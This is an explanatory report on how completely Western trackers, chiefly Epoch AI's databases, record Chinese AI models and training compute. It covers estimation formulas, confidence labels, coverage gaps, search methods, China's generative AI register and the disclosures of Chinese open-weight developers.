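# How fully Western compute databases record Chinese AI models and training runs

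## What do public compute databases record, and what can be missing from them?

Public compute databases, or trackers, list AI models and the hardware that trains and runs them. Organisations outside government compile and publish these databases. The best known belong to Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute founded in 2021. It keeps separate databases of models, computing clusters and data centres, which anyone can download. Trackers have become the usual source for comparing countries, especially the United States and China.

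Much of what officials and the public read on the subject is based on these few files. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) reworks Epoch AI's list of large models. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used the cluster data to chart national computing capacity, and warned that the Chinese figures were "lower-bound estimates". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, used Epoch AI's data to forecast how many models would cross a legal threshold. A gap in one of the files can therefore appear in several publications that look independent.

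Chinese sources offer a national figure for computing capacity. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a total of 788 EFLOPS by June 2025, released at a Chinese industry conference, which is the speed of roughly 790,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This figure measures how fast the country's chips could calculate, but not how much AI training they did. If negotiators of an international agreement had to state today how much training each country does, they would probably start from Epoch AI's database, which covers individual models and which Epoch AI calls the largest public one of its kind.

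The figures they settled on would be the treaty's baseline, the starting point for calculating limits, cuts or permitted growth. If a treaty let every party raise its yearly training by 20 percent, a party with a baseline of 100 units could go up to 120, regardless of how much training it had actually done before.

### The units

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), under the European Union's guidelines a model above 10^23 FLOP is presumed to be a general-purpose model, and one above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk.

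FLOP/s, easily confused with FLOP, is the rate at which hardware performs operations. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The amount of computation this represents depends on the chip, since an H100 can do about three times as much 16-bit arithmetic in an hour as its predecessor, the A100. To compare mixed stocks of hardware, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak performance. Epoch AI does this for data centres by adding up the chips' 8-bit peak performance and dividing by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

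No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. A run's utilisation is the share of the peak that it achieves. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs, while Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60 percent.

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so outsiders can count them. The download doesn't include the amount of training data or the number of chips used, so outsiders still depend on the developer for those figures.

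### Two ways to calculate training compute

The usual method counts operations from the model's design. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token forward through the model costs about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again. That makes six in all:

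training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The word "active" is needed for mixture-of-experts models, which include DeepSeek V3 and many others. Such a model divides much of its network into sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them to process each token, so the others do no arithmetic for that token. If the invented model had 100 billion parameters in total but used 10 billion for any one token, its training compute would still be 6 × 10^22 FLOP. An analyst who used the total parameter count would get a figure ten times too high.

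The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the short formula's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a small gap of about 6 percent.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak performance × utilisation

If the same invented run used 100 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, for 17 days at 40 percent utilisation, it took 40,800 GPU-hours, or about 147 million chip-seconds. Multiplying that by the peak speed and the utilisation gives 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the first answer. An outsider would rarely know the utilisation, though. Assuming 20 percent would give 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP, and 60 percent would give 8.8 × 10^22. A wrong guess about whether the chips used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers would change the result by another factor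 of two.

Epoch AI used both methods to estimate the training compute of Llama 2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. It got 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the reported 1.72 million GPU-hours and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from the parameter and token counts. Such agreement is common. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by a factor of two at most, even with some of the inputs guessed. If a developer published neither set of inputs, nobody can compare the two estimates. A third, weaker method, benchmark imputation, can still infer the model's compute from its test scores.

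Which method is better depends on who is making the estimate. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators, partly because developers guard their designs and data more closely than their chip use, and partly because the companies that rent out computing could confirm the chip numbers. Both preferences make sense, because Epoch AI works from published papers, while a regulator could demand logs. A treaty body might be in either position.

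### Models, clusters and data centres

Epoch AI counted 3,545 models in its database on 13 June 2026. The count in its guide to the database's fields has since reached 3,731. Each row can hold details including a model's developer, country, date, parameters, training data, hardware and compute, and users can select subsets of models. For example, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) separates "notable" models, which meet criteria such as citations, cost or use, from "large-scale" models, which were trained with at least 10^23 FLOP.

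Many fields are empty. According to Epoch AI, 1,429 of the 3,731 models, or 38 percent, have a figure for training compute, 23 percent for the number of chips, and 15 percent for training time. Only 63 models have a figure for the standard measure of utilisation.

The cluster database covers hardware instead. It lists over 500 groups of AI chips and was last updated in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) defines a cluster as a large number of these chips on one continuous campus, and requires systems built after 2024 to have the equivalent of at least 1,000 H100s. The evidence comes mostly from company announcements, news reports and existing lists of supercomputers.

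The data-centre database relies on evidence that companies find harder to hide. Epoch AI's staff locate a site, count its cooling units on satellite images, work out how much power its computers can draw, and estimate how many chips that power could run. Construction permits help where local governments publish them. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* launched the project with 13 sites in the United States. Epoch AI now lists 99 sites, most of them still American, with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of computing power. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.475 million H100s.

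Neither hardware database records training runs. The chips in a data centre are also used to run experiments and answer users' queries, so the hardware only gives an upper limit on training compute. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 16-bit precision. Satellite images can't show how much of that went into finished models.

### What the confidence labels mean

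Most rows in the model database carry a confidence label. Epoch AI defines the three main labels as 90 percent confidence intervals. A "Confident" value should be within a factor of 3 of the true value in either direction, a "Likely" value within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" value within a factor of about 31.

These margins are wide enough that a Confident figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is compatible with a true value of 0.7 × 10^25, which is below the European threshold. The range for a Speculative figure spans nearly a factor of a thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is Speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the training time. An estimate usually stays in the Confident class if only the utilisation figure is missing.

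A model's confidence label describes the most uncertain of three fields (compute, parameters and training data size), excluding any that are empty. A model with a well-documented parameter count and no compute figure can therefore still be labeled Confident. This makes the number of Confident rows for a country a poor measure of how well anyone knows that country's training compute.

### Four ways for the record to fail

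People tend to speak of undercounting as one problem. It helps to separate four failures, because they distort national figures differently:

| Failure | Country's number of models | Country's total compute | World total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is absent | Too low | Too low | Too low |
| The model is listed without compute | Correct | Too low | Too low |
| The compute figure is wrong | Correct | Too high or too low | Too high or too low |
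| The compute is credited to the wrong country | Too low for one, too high for another | Too low for one, too high for another | Correct |

A model can be missing from a database because its developer never announced it, because the database's staff didn't come across it, or because it is new. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days but says that lesser ones can take months. Delayed models are eventually added, but a secret model may never be. The effect of a missing model on a national total depends on its size, so leaving out one large model could lower the total more than leaving out a hundred small ones.

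By far the most common failure is listing a model without its training compute, which happens for 2,302 of the 3,731 models. This is easy to overlook because charts of training compute leave these models out, and anyone who adds up the compute column counts each of them as zero. Many are surely small. Epoch AI marks 521 models as certainly or possibly above 10^23 FLOP, and a missing compute figure for one of those would matter far more to a treaty about large training runs.

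Compute estimates can be too high or too low. Using a model's total parameters instead of its active ones raises the estimate, and assuming too low a utilisation lowers it. These errors partly cancel in a sum over many models, unless the same mistaken assumption affects all of them or a few very large runs make up most of the total.

Databases can credit the same compute to different countries because they assign countries by different criteria. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia. The model database counts the run as Chinese because it assigns models by the developer's organisation, while a hardware database would list the chips under Malaysia. Both entries are correct, but a treaty that limited training on each party's territory would count the run under Malaysia, and one that limited each party's companies would count it under China. Hardware records seldom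 show who was using the machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) says that many of the systems it lists are available remotely through cloud services, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* reports that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use.

Reused models cause a less obvious version of the problem. Epoch AI includes in a model's training compute the compute of any pretrained model that it builds on. If a Chinese firm takes an American open-weight model trained with 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with 10^22 FLOP, Epoch AI records the firm's model at 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP, almost all of it from the American run. Someone who then adds up the rows by country counts the American run twice, once for each country, and overstates China's total. In principle one can subtract the duplicate, but the database lists a base model for 709 models and a separate figure for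 the further training for only 260.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of what exists that a tracker records. A tracker provides the number recorded but not the total. A list of 500 clusters, for example, doesn't show whether the world has 600 or 5,000, so calculating coverage requires an estimate of the total from another source.

Such estimates exist for hardware. Epoch AI compares the computing capacity at its data-centre sites with a separate count of AI chips sold worldwide. On 6 November 2026 it put coverage at 45 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 78 percent, which implies a true total between 1.3 and 3.3 times what the database shows. For the older cluster database, Epoch AI estimated coverage of 10 to 20 percent in early 2025.

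Low coverage distorts a comparison between countries only when coverage differs between them. Suppose a tracker records 60 units of hardware in one country and 15 in another, a ratio of four to one. If it covers 60 percent of the first country's hardware and 30 percent of the second's, the real totals are 100 and 50, a ratio of two to one. A worldwide coverage figure does not show such differences. In the cluster database, coverage varied widely across companies, from 43 percent for Meta to zero for Apple.

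There is reason to doubt that better estimates of total compute will always raise China's share. In 2025 Tao cited Epoch AI estimates that China had roughly 15 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* now features an October 2026 analysis of customs records in which about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72 percent in the United States. The two figures cover different periods and may not measure quite the same thing, so the difference does not prove that the earlier estimate was too high.

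Coverage is harder to measure for models than for chips, because training runs leave no records comparable to sales figures and customs declarations. Epoch AI therefore describes the coverage of its model database in words rather than numbers, as most thorough for language and vision models since 2018 and probably worse in specialised fields such as audio. Estimating how many Chinese models it misses requires checking it against other lists of models, which also have gaps.

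## How do English-language trackers find Chinese models, and how many do they miss?

Epoch AI finds Chinese models through search engines, leaderboards and download sites. Its fullest account of this work is *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, April 2024), an attempt to list every model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

### Searching in Chinese

The three researchers searched in 15 languages besides English because they expected English-language media to miss many models built elsewhere. For Chinese, they translated keywords such as "chatbot", "trillion parameter" and "large AI model" with Google Translate and searched for them on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. They listed any AI models they found in the first 100 results for each keyword, then researched each model to judge whether its training had exceeded 10^23 FLOP.

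They described Chinese-language media as one of their most fruitful sources. It led them to many large models they hadn't known about, though they didn't say how many. They also looked for models missing from the database on two leaderboards, SuperCLUE and OpenCompass, which rank language models by their scores on Chinese-language tests.

Other sources covered all countries at once. On Hugging Face, a large site for downloading open-weight models, they searched for models with at least 1 billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. They also went through Papers With Code, a collection of research papers, and Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The company blogs and press releases they reviewed came from Anthropic, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, none of which is Chinese.

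The resulting list had 81 models: 43 from the United States, 19 from China, 6 from the United Kingdom, and the rest from other countries or international collaborations. Another 86 might have passed the threshold, but their developers had published too little to confirm it. Twelve of the 19 Chinese models (63 percent) were open-weight, compared with 26 of the other 62 (42 percent). Chinese developers may have released the weights of a larger share of their models. A search that relies heavily on download sites would also produce this pattern if it missed closed Chinese models, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from the counts alone.

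Rahman and colleagues also set up an automated version of the foreign-language search. It covered five languages a month, so it searched in Chinese once every three months. Epoch AI now says that it runs a weekly automated search through Google's search interface, that staff also add models, and that major models should generally enter the database within two weeks. Its description doesn't mention Baidu, and if the weekly search uses only Google, it may cover the Chinese web less well than the 2024 manual search did.

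### Searching above 10^25 FLOP

In mid-2025 Epoch AI published a narrower search, for models above 10^25 FLOP. It first reviewed all the recent releases of seven developers that it knew had enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, the only Chinese company on the list. It looked briefly at other developers in the database, including Alibaba, Baidu and Anthropic, so the shortlist didn't single out Chinese firms. Still, choosing developers by their known hardware puts Chinese ones at a disadvantage, since outsiders know less about their chips.

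To find lesser-known developers, the staff looked for models with high test scores. On general leaderboards, they considered any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). They used a lower threshold on CompassRank and CompassArena, two leaderboards that focus on China, so this step if anything favored Chinese models. There they considered every model that outscored models trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3 70B.

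Epoch AI's final list had 33 models, four of them Chinese: ByteDance's Doubao-pro (2.5 × 10^25 FLOP), Zhipu AI's GLM-4 (1.2 × 10^25) and GLM-4-Plus (3.6 × 10^25), and Huawei's Pangu Ultra (1.1 × 10^25). Together these four total 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of the estimate for xAI's Grok-3. Adding one overlooked Chinese model of 10^26 FLOP would more than double the Chinese total.

The count could also be too high. GLM-4 and Pangu Ultra are so close to the threshold that a modest error in either estimate would take the model off the list. However, Epoch AI also named 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out, including the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance.

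Epoch AI still displays the list of 33, although its full database has since grown to 3,731 models. The counts of Chinese models below come from Epoch AI's data at different dates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, published the last count.

| Date of the data | Models counted | All countries | China | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Above 10^23 FLOP | 81 | 19 | 23% |
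| January 2025 | Any size, with a compute figure | 2,233 | 485 | 22% |
| Mid-2025 | Above 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 4 | 12% |
| February 2026 | Notable models released in 2025 | 95 | 30 | 32% |

The rows count different things, so the last column doesn't show a trend. Country tallies can also count a model twice. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), the latest version of the chart based on Epoch AI's data, counts a model with authors in two countries once for each country. This raises China's count whenever a Chinese laboratory works with a foreign one.

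### What the searches overlook

A keyword search finds models that people describe using the search terms. The usual Chinese term is 大模型, literally "big model", but a machine translation of "large AI model" may produce a different term. Stopping after 100 results also favours models that many websites have covered.

Leaderboards miss other kinds of models. If a company doesn't offer a closed model to the public, nobody outside the company can test it, so it has no independent score. A search for high scores also misses models that used a lot of compute inefficiently. Missing these inefficient runs would matter for a treaty that limits training compute, because they count towards the limit as much as efficient ones.

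Industrial and state models are probably the largest group that these methods miss. Rahman and colleagues warned that companies selling software to other businesses often keep technical details to themselves, though their examples were Western, such as the security firm Darktrace. A Chinese bank or ministry that trains a model for its own staff has even less reason to announce it. Some state-owned companies do publish. The *Models Table*, a list of more than 800 language models on the website LifeArchitect.ai, includes two 2024 models from China Telecom's research institute, one with 115 billion parameters and one, still unnamed, with a trillion. Most in-house models are probably small or adapted from somebody else's open-weight model, so adding them all would raise the number of Chinese models a lot but China's total compute much less.

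Product names can also make counts wrong. If a company releases a newly trained model under an old product name, a tracker may miss the new run. A company can also sell one trained model under two names, and a tracker that lists both will count a single run twice. The *Models Table* has separate entries for ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, both at 200 billion parameters, but doesn't show whether they share a training run. Epoch AI reduces double counting by preferring the version of a model that used the most compute, and by leaving variants off its list of models above 10^25 FLOP if the model they were built on is already there. This makes its number of models lower than the number of product names, but it is the right choice for adding up compute.

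For some Chinese products, it is unclear whether a separate model even exists. Rahman and colleagues thought that ByteDance's Tako, a chatbot inside TikTok, almost certainly didn't run on GPT-4, but they couldn't tell how much compute or data had gone into it.

Some models enter Epoch AI's database late, and two statements about the AI Index give a rough idea of how many. The Next Web (2026) reports that China's count of notable models doubled from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025, while Stanford HAI states that releases fell over the same period in every major region. Both can be true only if the figure of 15 is an old one, presumably from the previous year's edition, and Epoch AI's data now contain more than 30 Chinese notable models from 2024. Stanford HAI warns that Epoch AI keeps adding models and that yearly totals may not match earlier editions.

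If that reading is correct, the first count of China's notable models for 2024 included fewer than half of those the database now records. Part of the increase may come from staff later marking models they already knew about as notable, rather than discovering more models. The American count for 2024 must have risen as well, so the delay doesn't affect China alone. The count of 30 Chinese models for 2025 will probably rise too, because it comes from a snapshot taken on 12 February 2026, only six weeks after the year ended.

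### How the notability rules filter

Most published comparisons use only Epoch AI's notable models, so a Chinese model can be in the database and still be absent from the headline figure. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it meets any one of six criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater
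- more than one million monthly users
- the best performance at the time on a recognised test
- comparable historical significance
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

The cost criterion becomes harder to meet as the leading companies spend more, because the threshold is 1 percent of the cost of the world's most expensive model, with a minimum of $1 million. The minimum applies when that model costs $50 million, but the threshold rises to $10 million once a developer spends $1 billion on a model. American developers train the most compute-intensive models, so in practice their spending sets the threshold for Chinese ones. A Chinese company that trains $5 million models every year could therefore have them qualify on cost one year but not the next.

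A cheap model can still qualify if its app has a million monthly users, and the staff may include a model that is unusually cheap for its performance. The citation criterion helps Chinese companies less if they announce models without an academic paper. A leading test score counts only if the test is established, for example with 100 citations or with ten submissions from at least three research groups. Chinese-language tests can meet these conditions, but new ones may take a while to do so.

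Tencent is an example of how much the filter can remove. The AI Index ranks organisations by their number of notable models in 2025, from OpenAI with 19 down to organisations with one. Alibaba is third with 11. Tencent isn't in the ranking, so the index counted at most one notable model from it. The *Models Table* lists six Tencent models for the same year. The filter is meant to exclude small models, and some of the six are small, but two have 389 billion parameters and one has 406 billion.

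When Epoch AI studied how fast Chinese training runs were growing, it dropped its notability requirement because Chinese models had historically been less likely to meet it. It took a January 2025 snapshot of its full database, kept the language models that had at any time been among the ten largest models in China or in the rest of the world, and fitted a trend line to each group. Since late 2021, the training compute of the leading Chinese models had grown 2.9-fold a year, compared with 4.8-fold elsewhere.

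Dropping the rule brings back models that the filter removed, but not models that the search never found. If Chinese models take longer to reach the database, the newest and largest ones will be missing from the end of the Chinese line, and its slope will be too low. Epoch AI checked the result using only the largest model on each side and got similar rates, 3.1 and 4.2 times a year. That check used the same snapshot of the database, so it would miss the same models.

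### Other lists as a check

The AI Index and Our World in Data both take their model counts from Epoch AI, so neither can be used as an independent check on Epoch AI's coverage. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's research note, repeats the AI Index's data and reports that the number of Chinese models has grown 22-fold since 2018, against nearly sevenfold for American ones. Some of the Chinese growth may come from better searching, since Epoch AI's staff made a special effort to find Chinese models. SuperCLUE and OpenCompass have separate origins, but Epoch AI has already taken names from both, so finding those names in its database is weak evidence that its coverage is complete.

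China's internet regulator keeps a register of generative AI services that is compiled independently of Epoch AI. Companies must file a service before offering it to the Chinese public if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They had filed 748 services by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, including 133 added for September and October, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

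Dividing Epoch AI's count of Chinese models by China's 1,245 registered generative AI services would not measure coverage, because a registered service is not a training run. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that the registration totals equal neither the number of models developed nor the number of companies. The regulator keeps a separate count of applications that call a filed model directly, which reached 955 by the end of October. Even so, a company can file a service after lightly adapting an open-weight model that another company trained.

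One filing can also cover many training runs. etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026) reports the filing numbers attached to iPhones sold in China. The number for Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, the Chinese name of its Qwen models, ends in 20230901, which suggests a September 2023 filing, and it was still in use in October 2026. Over those three years, the *Models Table* records Qwen versions 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, most of them in several sizes.

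The register also includes services from companies outside China. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reports that Apple received approval for iPhones in July 2026 and registered its service for tablets and laptops in November. Apple had reportedly trained a language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support. A database that assigns models by the developer's headquarters would count that model as American, even though the register would list the service in China.

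The register and Epoch AI's list overlap only in part. At the end of 2024 the register held 302 services (calculated by subtraction from MLex's figures), while Epoch AI's snapshot from a week later had 485 Chinese models with a compute figure. Epoch AI's list was longer because it includes research models and models that predate the register, neither of which needed a filing. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) confirms that the duty to file falls on service providers, so a company that trains a model only for internal use does not have to file.

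The register is more useful as a list of names. A researcher could search Epoch AI's database for each company that has filed a service and investigate any that are missing. This wouldn't give a coverage percentage, but it would show which developers the English-language search had missed.

Another Chinese registration system could affect which models trackers find in future. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them related to models. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have since registered and released open-weight models. If other companies keep their models closed instead, trackers will find fewer Chinese models on download sites. The commerce ministry says most AI technology can still be exported and that it will simplify exports of open-source technology, so the effect may be small.

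### Estimating the total from two lists

Two incomplete lists of the same thing can give an estimate of how many items neither of them contains. Biologists count wild animals this way, by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch carry marks. For models the formula is:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap

Suppose one tracker lists 60 Chinese models, another lists 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The first tracker has 40 of the second one's 50 models, or 80 percent. If it has also found 80 percent of all Chinese models, the total is 60 ÷ 0.8, or 75. The two lists together contain 70 different models, so an estimated five are missing from both.

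This works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a model more likely to appear on the other. AI model trackers don't meet that condition, because they read the same announcements and visit the same download sites. Suppose there are 120 Chinese models, 45 of which their developers never announced. Both trackers draw from the 75 announced models, the overlap is still 40, and the formula still gives 75, which is 45 too low.

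Other mistakes push the estimate up. If ten of the 40 shared models have different names on the two lists and nobody matches them, the overlap falls to 30 and the estimate rises to 100. The estimate also rises if one list specialises in open-weight models and the other in closed ones. Chinese companies often rename products, so an analyst would have to match the names by hand.

The search by Rahman and colleagues shows how much the estimate of missing models depends on which lists are compared. Their searches of the academic literature found no large model that their other methods had missed. When every model on the second list is already on the first, the formula gives a total equal to the first list, as if no models were missing. Yet their Baidu searches found many large models that the existing database lacked. Models with academic papers are easy to find by any method, so the academic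 searches provide little evidence about how many other models are missing.

The *Models Table* is probably the best available list to compare with Epoch AI's database when estimating how many Chinese models are missed. About 40 of the roughly 130 models in its section for 2026 come from Chinese developers, including less famous ones such as YuanLab and Nanbeige. The comparison would require restricting both lists to the same period and kind of model, then matching the names. Nobody appears to have published one. If the matching was careful, the result would be best read as a minimum, because both lists depend on publicity.

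### Is coverage better at the frontier?

Epoch AI accepts that its coverage may be worse for Chinese models, but believes the problem is limited for frontier models, those trained with the most compute. There is good reason to think so, because a company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on a model usually wants customers, and the launch brings news reports and test scores. A tracker is therefore very unlikely to miss a new flagship model from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

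The *Models Table* lists several Chinese models from 2023 and 2024 at one trillion parameters, including Baidu's ERNIE 4.0, StepFun's Step-2, Huawei's PanGu 5.0 Super and the unnamed China Telecom model. None of them is on Epoch AI's list of 33, but they may have used less than the list's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model that uses all of its trillion parameters for every token reaches that threshold after about 1.7 trillion training tokens, while a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 17 trillion. The *Models Table* records only total parameters, and some of its sizes must be guesses, because it gives them even for companies such as Anthropic that don't publish any.

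Epoch AI's claim is therefore believable as far as it concerns which models exist, since Epoch probably knows of nearly every very large model that a Chinese company has announced. It is much less clear that Epoch knows which of them passed 10^25 FLOP, because that depends on how well it can estimate compute that developers don't report.

None of these lists can test the claim for models that nobody announced. Rahman and colleagues wrote that they didn't know how many large models had gone unnoticed because laboratories kept them secret. They thought it would be useful to identify the organisations able to train such models, but left that to others. That work would start from who has enough chips and money, so it wouldn't depend on what those organisations publicise.

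## What do Chinese developers disclose about their training runs?

Chinese companies that release open-weight models tend to describe the models in detail but say much less about the hardware used to train them. Outsiders can therefore often estimate how much computation a training run used, but can seldom check the estimate against the number of chips, the GPU-hours or the cost.

The table below covers six recent models from four companies. DeepSeek's figures come from its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and those of Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, come from *GLM-5* (2026). The figures for Moonshot AI's Kimi models come from the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) and from the model card for *Kimi K3*, the summary page that accompanies the download. Meituan, best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0 in 2026. The model's size comes from The Next Web's *China's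 Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*, and its token count comes from *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, a newsletter's account of the model card.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute before post-training (6 × active × tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
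| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Zhipu GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Not on the model card | Needs a guess at the tokens |
| Meituan LongCat-2.0 (2026) | 1.6 trillion | Not in the launch coverage | Over 35 trillion | Needs a guess at the active parameters |

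All four companies publish their model weights, so the table probably shows the most that Chinese developers disclose. It leaves out Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Xiaomi and MiniMax, some of which keep their best models closed.

### How far the published figures go

Applying the formula to two published numbers puts V4-Pro's training compute 3 percent below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Rounding in DeepSeek's figures couldn't bring the total above the threshold, but the operations that the formula omits could. For Llama 3.1 405B, those operations came to about 6 percent. The share may be smaller for V4-Pro, because DeepSeek redesigned the part of the model that needs more computation as the text gets longer.

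The active parameter count matters more than any other figure in the table. Putting V4-Pro's total of 1.6 trillion parameters into the formula would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 33 times too high. News coverage usually leads with the total. TechRadar, for example, describes LongCat-2.0 as roughly level with V4-Pro in scale because both have 1.6 trillion parameters, but that total is a poor guide to how much compute either model took to train.

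Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used to train Kimi K3, so the model's training compute can only be estimated. Each trillion tokens would have taken about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the total passed 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot used more than about 16 trillion. Training K3 would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP with K2's 15.5 trillion tokens, or 2.1 × 10^25 with V4-Pro's 33 trillion. Moonshot also claims that K3 improves "overall scaling efficiency" about 2.5 times over K2, but that ratio can't be converted into an amount of compute.

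Meituan did not disclose the active parameter count for LongCat-2.0. If the model activates about 3 percent of its parameters, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro does, the run took 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Meituan's previous model used a larger share. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), it had 560 billion parameters and activated between 18.6 and 31.3 billion for each token, depending on how demanding the context was. The average was 27 billion, or nearly 5 percent. The same share would put LongCat-2.0 at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

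Anyone who downloads a model can read its structure. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a study of how language models store and retrieve information, did this for K3 and counted 93 layers, 69 of one type and 24 of another, which matches Moonshot's card. Outsiders should likewise be able to fill the gap on LongCat-2.0's active parameters by measuring them from the weights. K3's token count can't be recovered from its weights, so it depends on what Moonshot chooses to report.

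Open weights therefore don't guarantee a compute estimate. They let outsiders verify the parameter count, and most of these companies also report the other input to the formula, the number of training tokens. For these two models, which are each missing one number, plausible guesses differ by a factor of about two at most, less than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for a Confident figure.

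Three models in the table are close to 10^25 FLOP or probably above it. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above that threshold had four Chinese entries, so anyone still using it will probably undercount China's large runs simply because the list is old.

Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on K2 through joint pre-training on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. If those tokens were in addition to K2's, the two rounds of training took about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP in total, twice as much as K2 alone. An analyst who treated K2.5 as a light revision would then miss half of that compute.

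### Chips, GPU-hours and cost

DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 gave the GPU-hours and dollar cost of training in its introduction. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* gives neither. The report's description of the training set-up includes details such as a peak learning rate of 2.0 × 10^-4 and a maximum batch of 94.4 million tokens, but doesn't name a chip or say how long training took. The FLOP comparisons at the front of the report are for running the finished model rather than training it. On very long texts, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as many operations per token as V3.2.

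Elsewhere, DeepSeek says it tested software on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips. The software lets chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. The test shows only that the software runs on these chips, and the speed-ups that DeepSeek reports are for running models. Readers could easily mistake the test for evidence that Huawei chips trained V4.

Zhipu's account of GLM-5 could be misread in a similar way. The company says it adapted the model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads and Cambricon, with work ranging from low-level code to the software that serves users. This is good evidence that GLM-5 can run on those platforms, but it doesn't show which chips trained the model.

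In K3's model card, Moonshot AI names the chips it used for some of the tests. It even notes that it ran one test on Nvidia's H20, while the official version used the H100. The card does not list the chips used for training.

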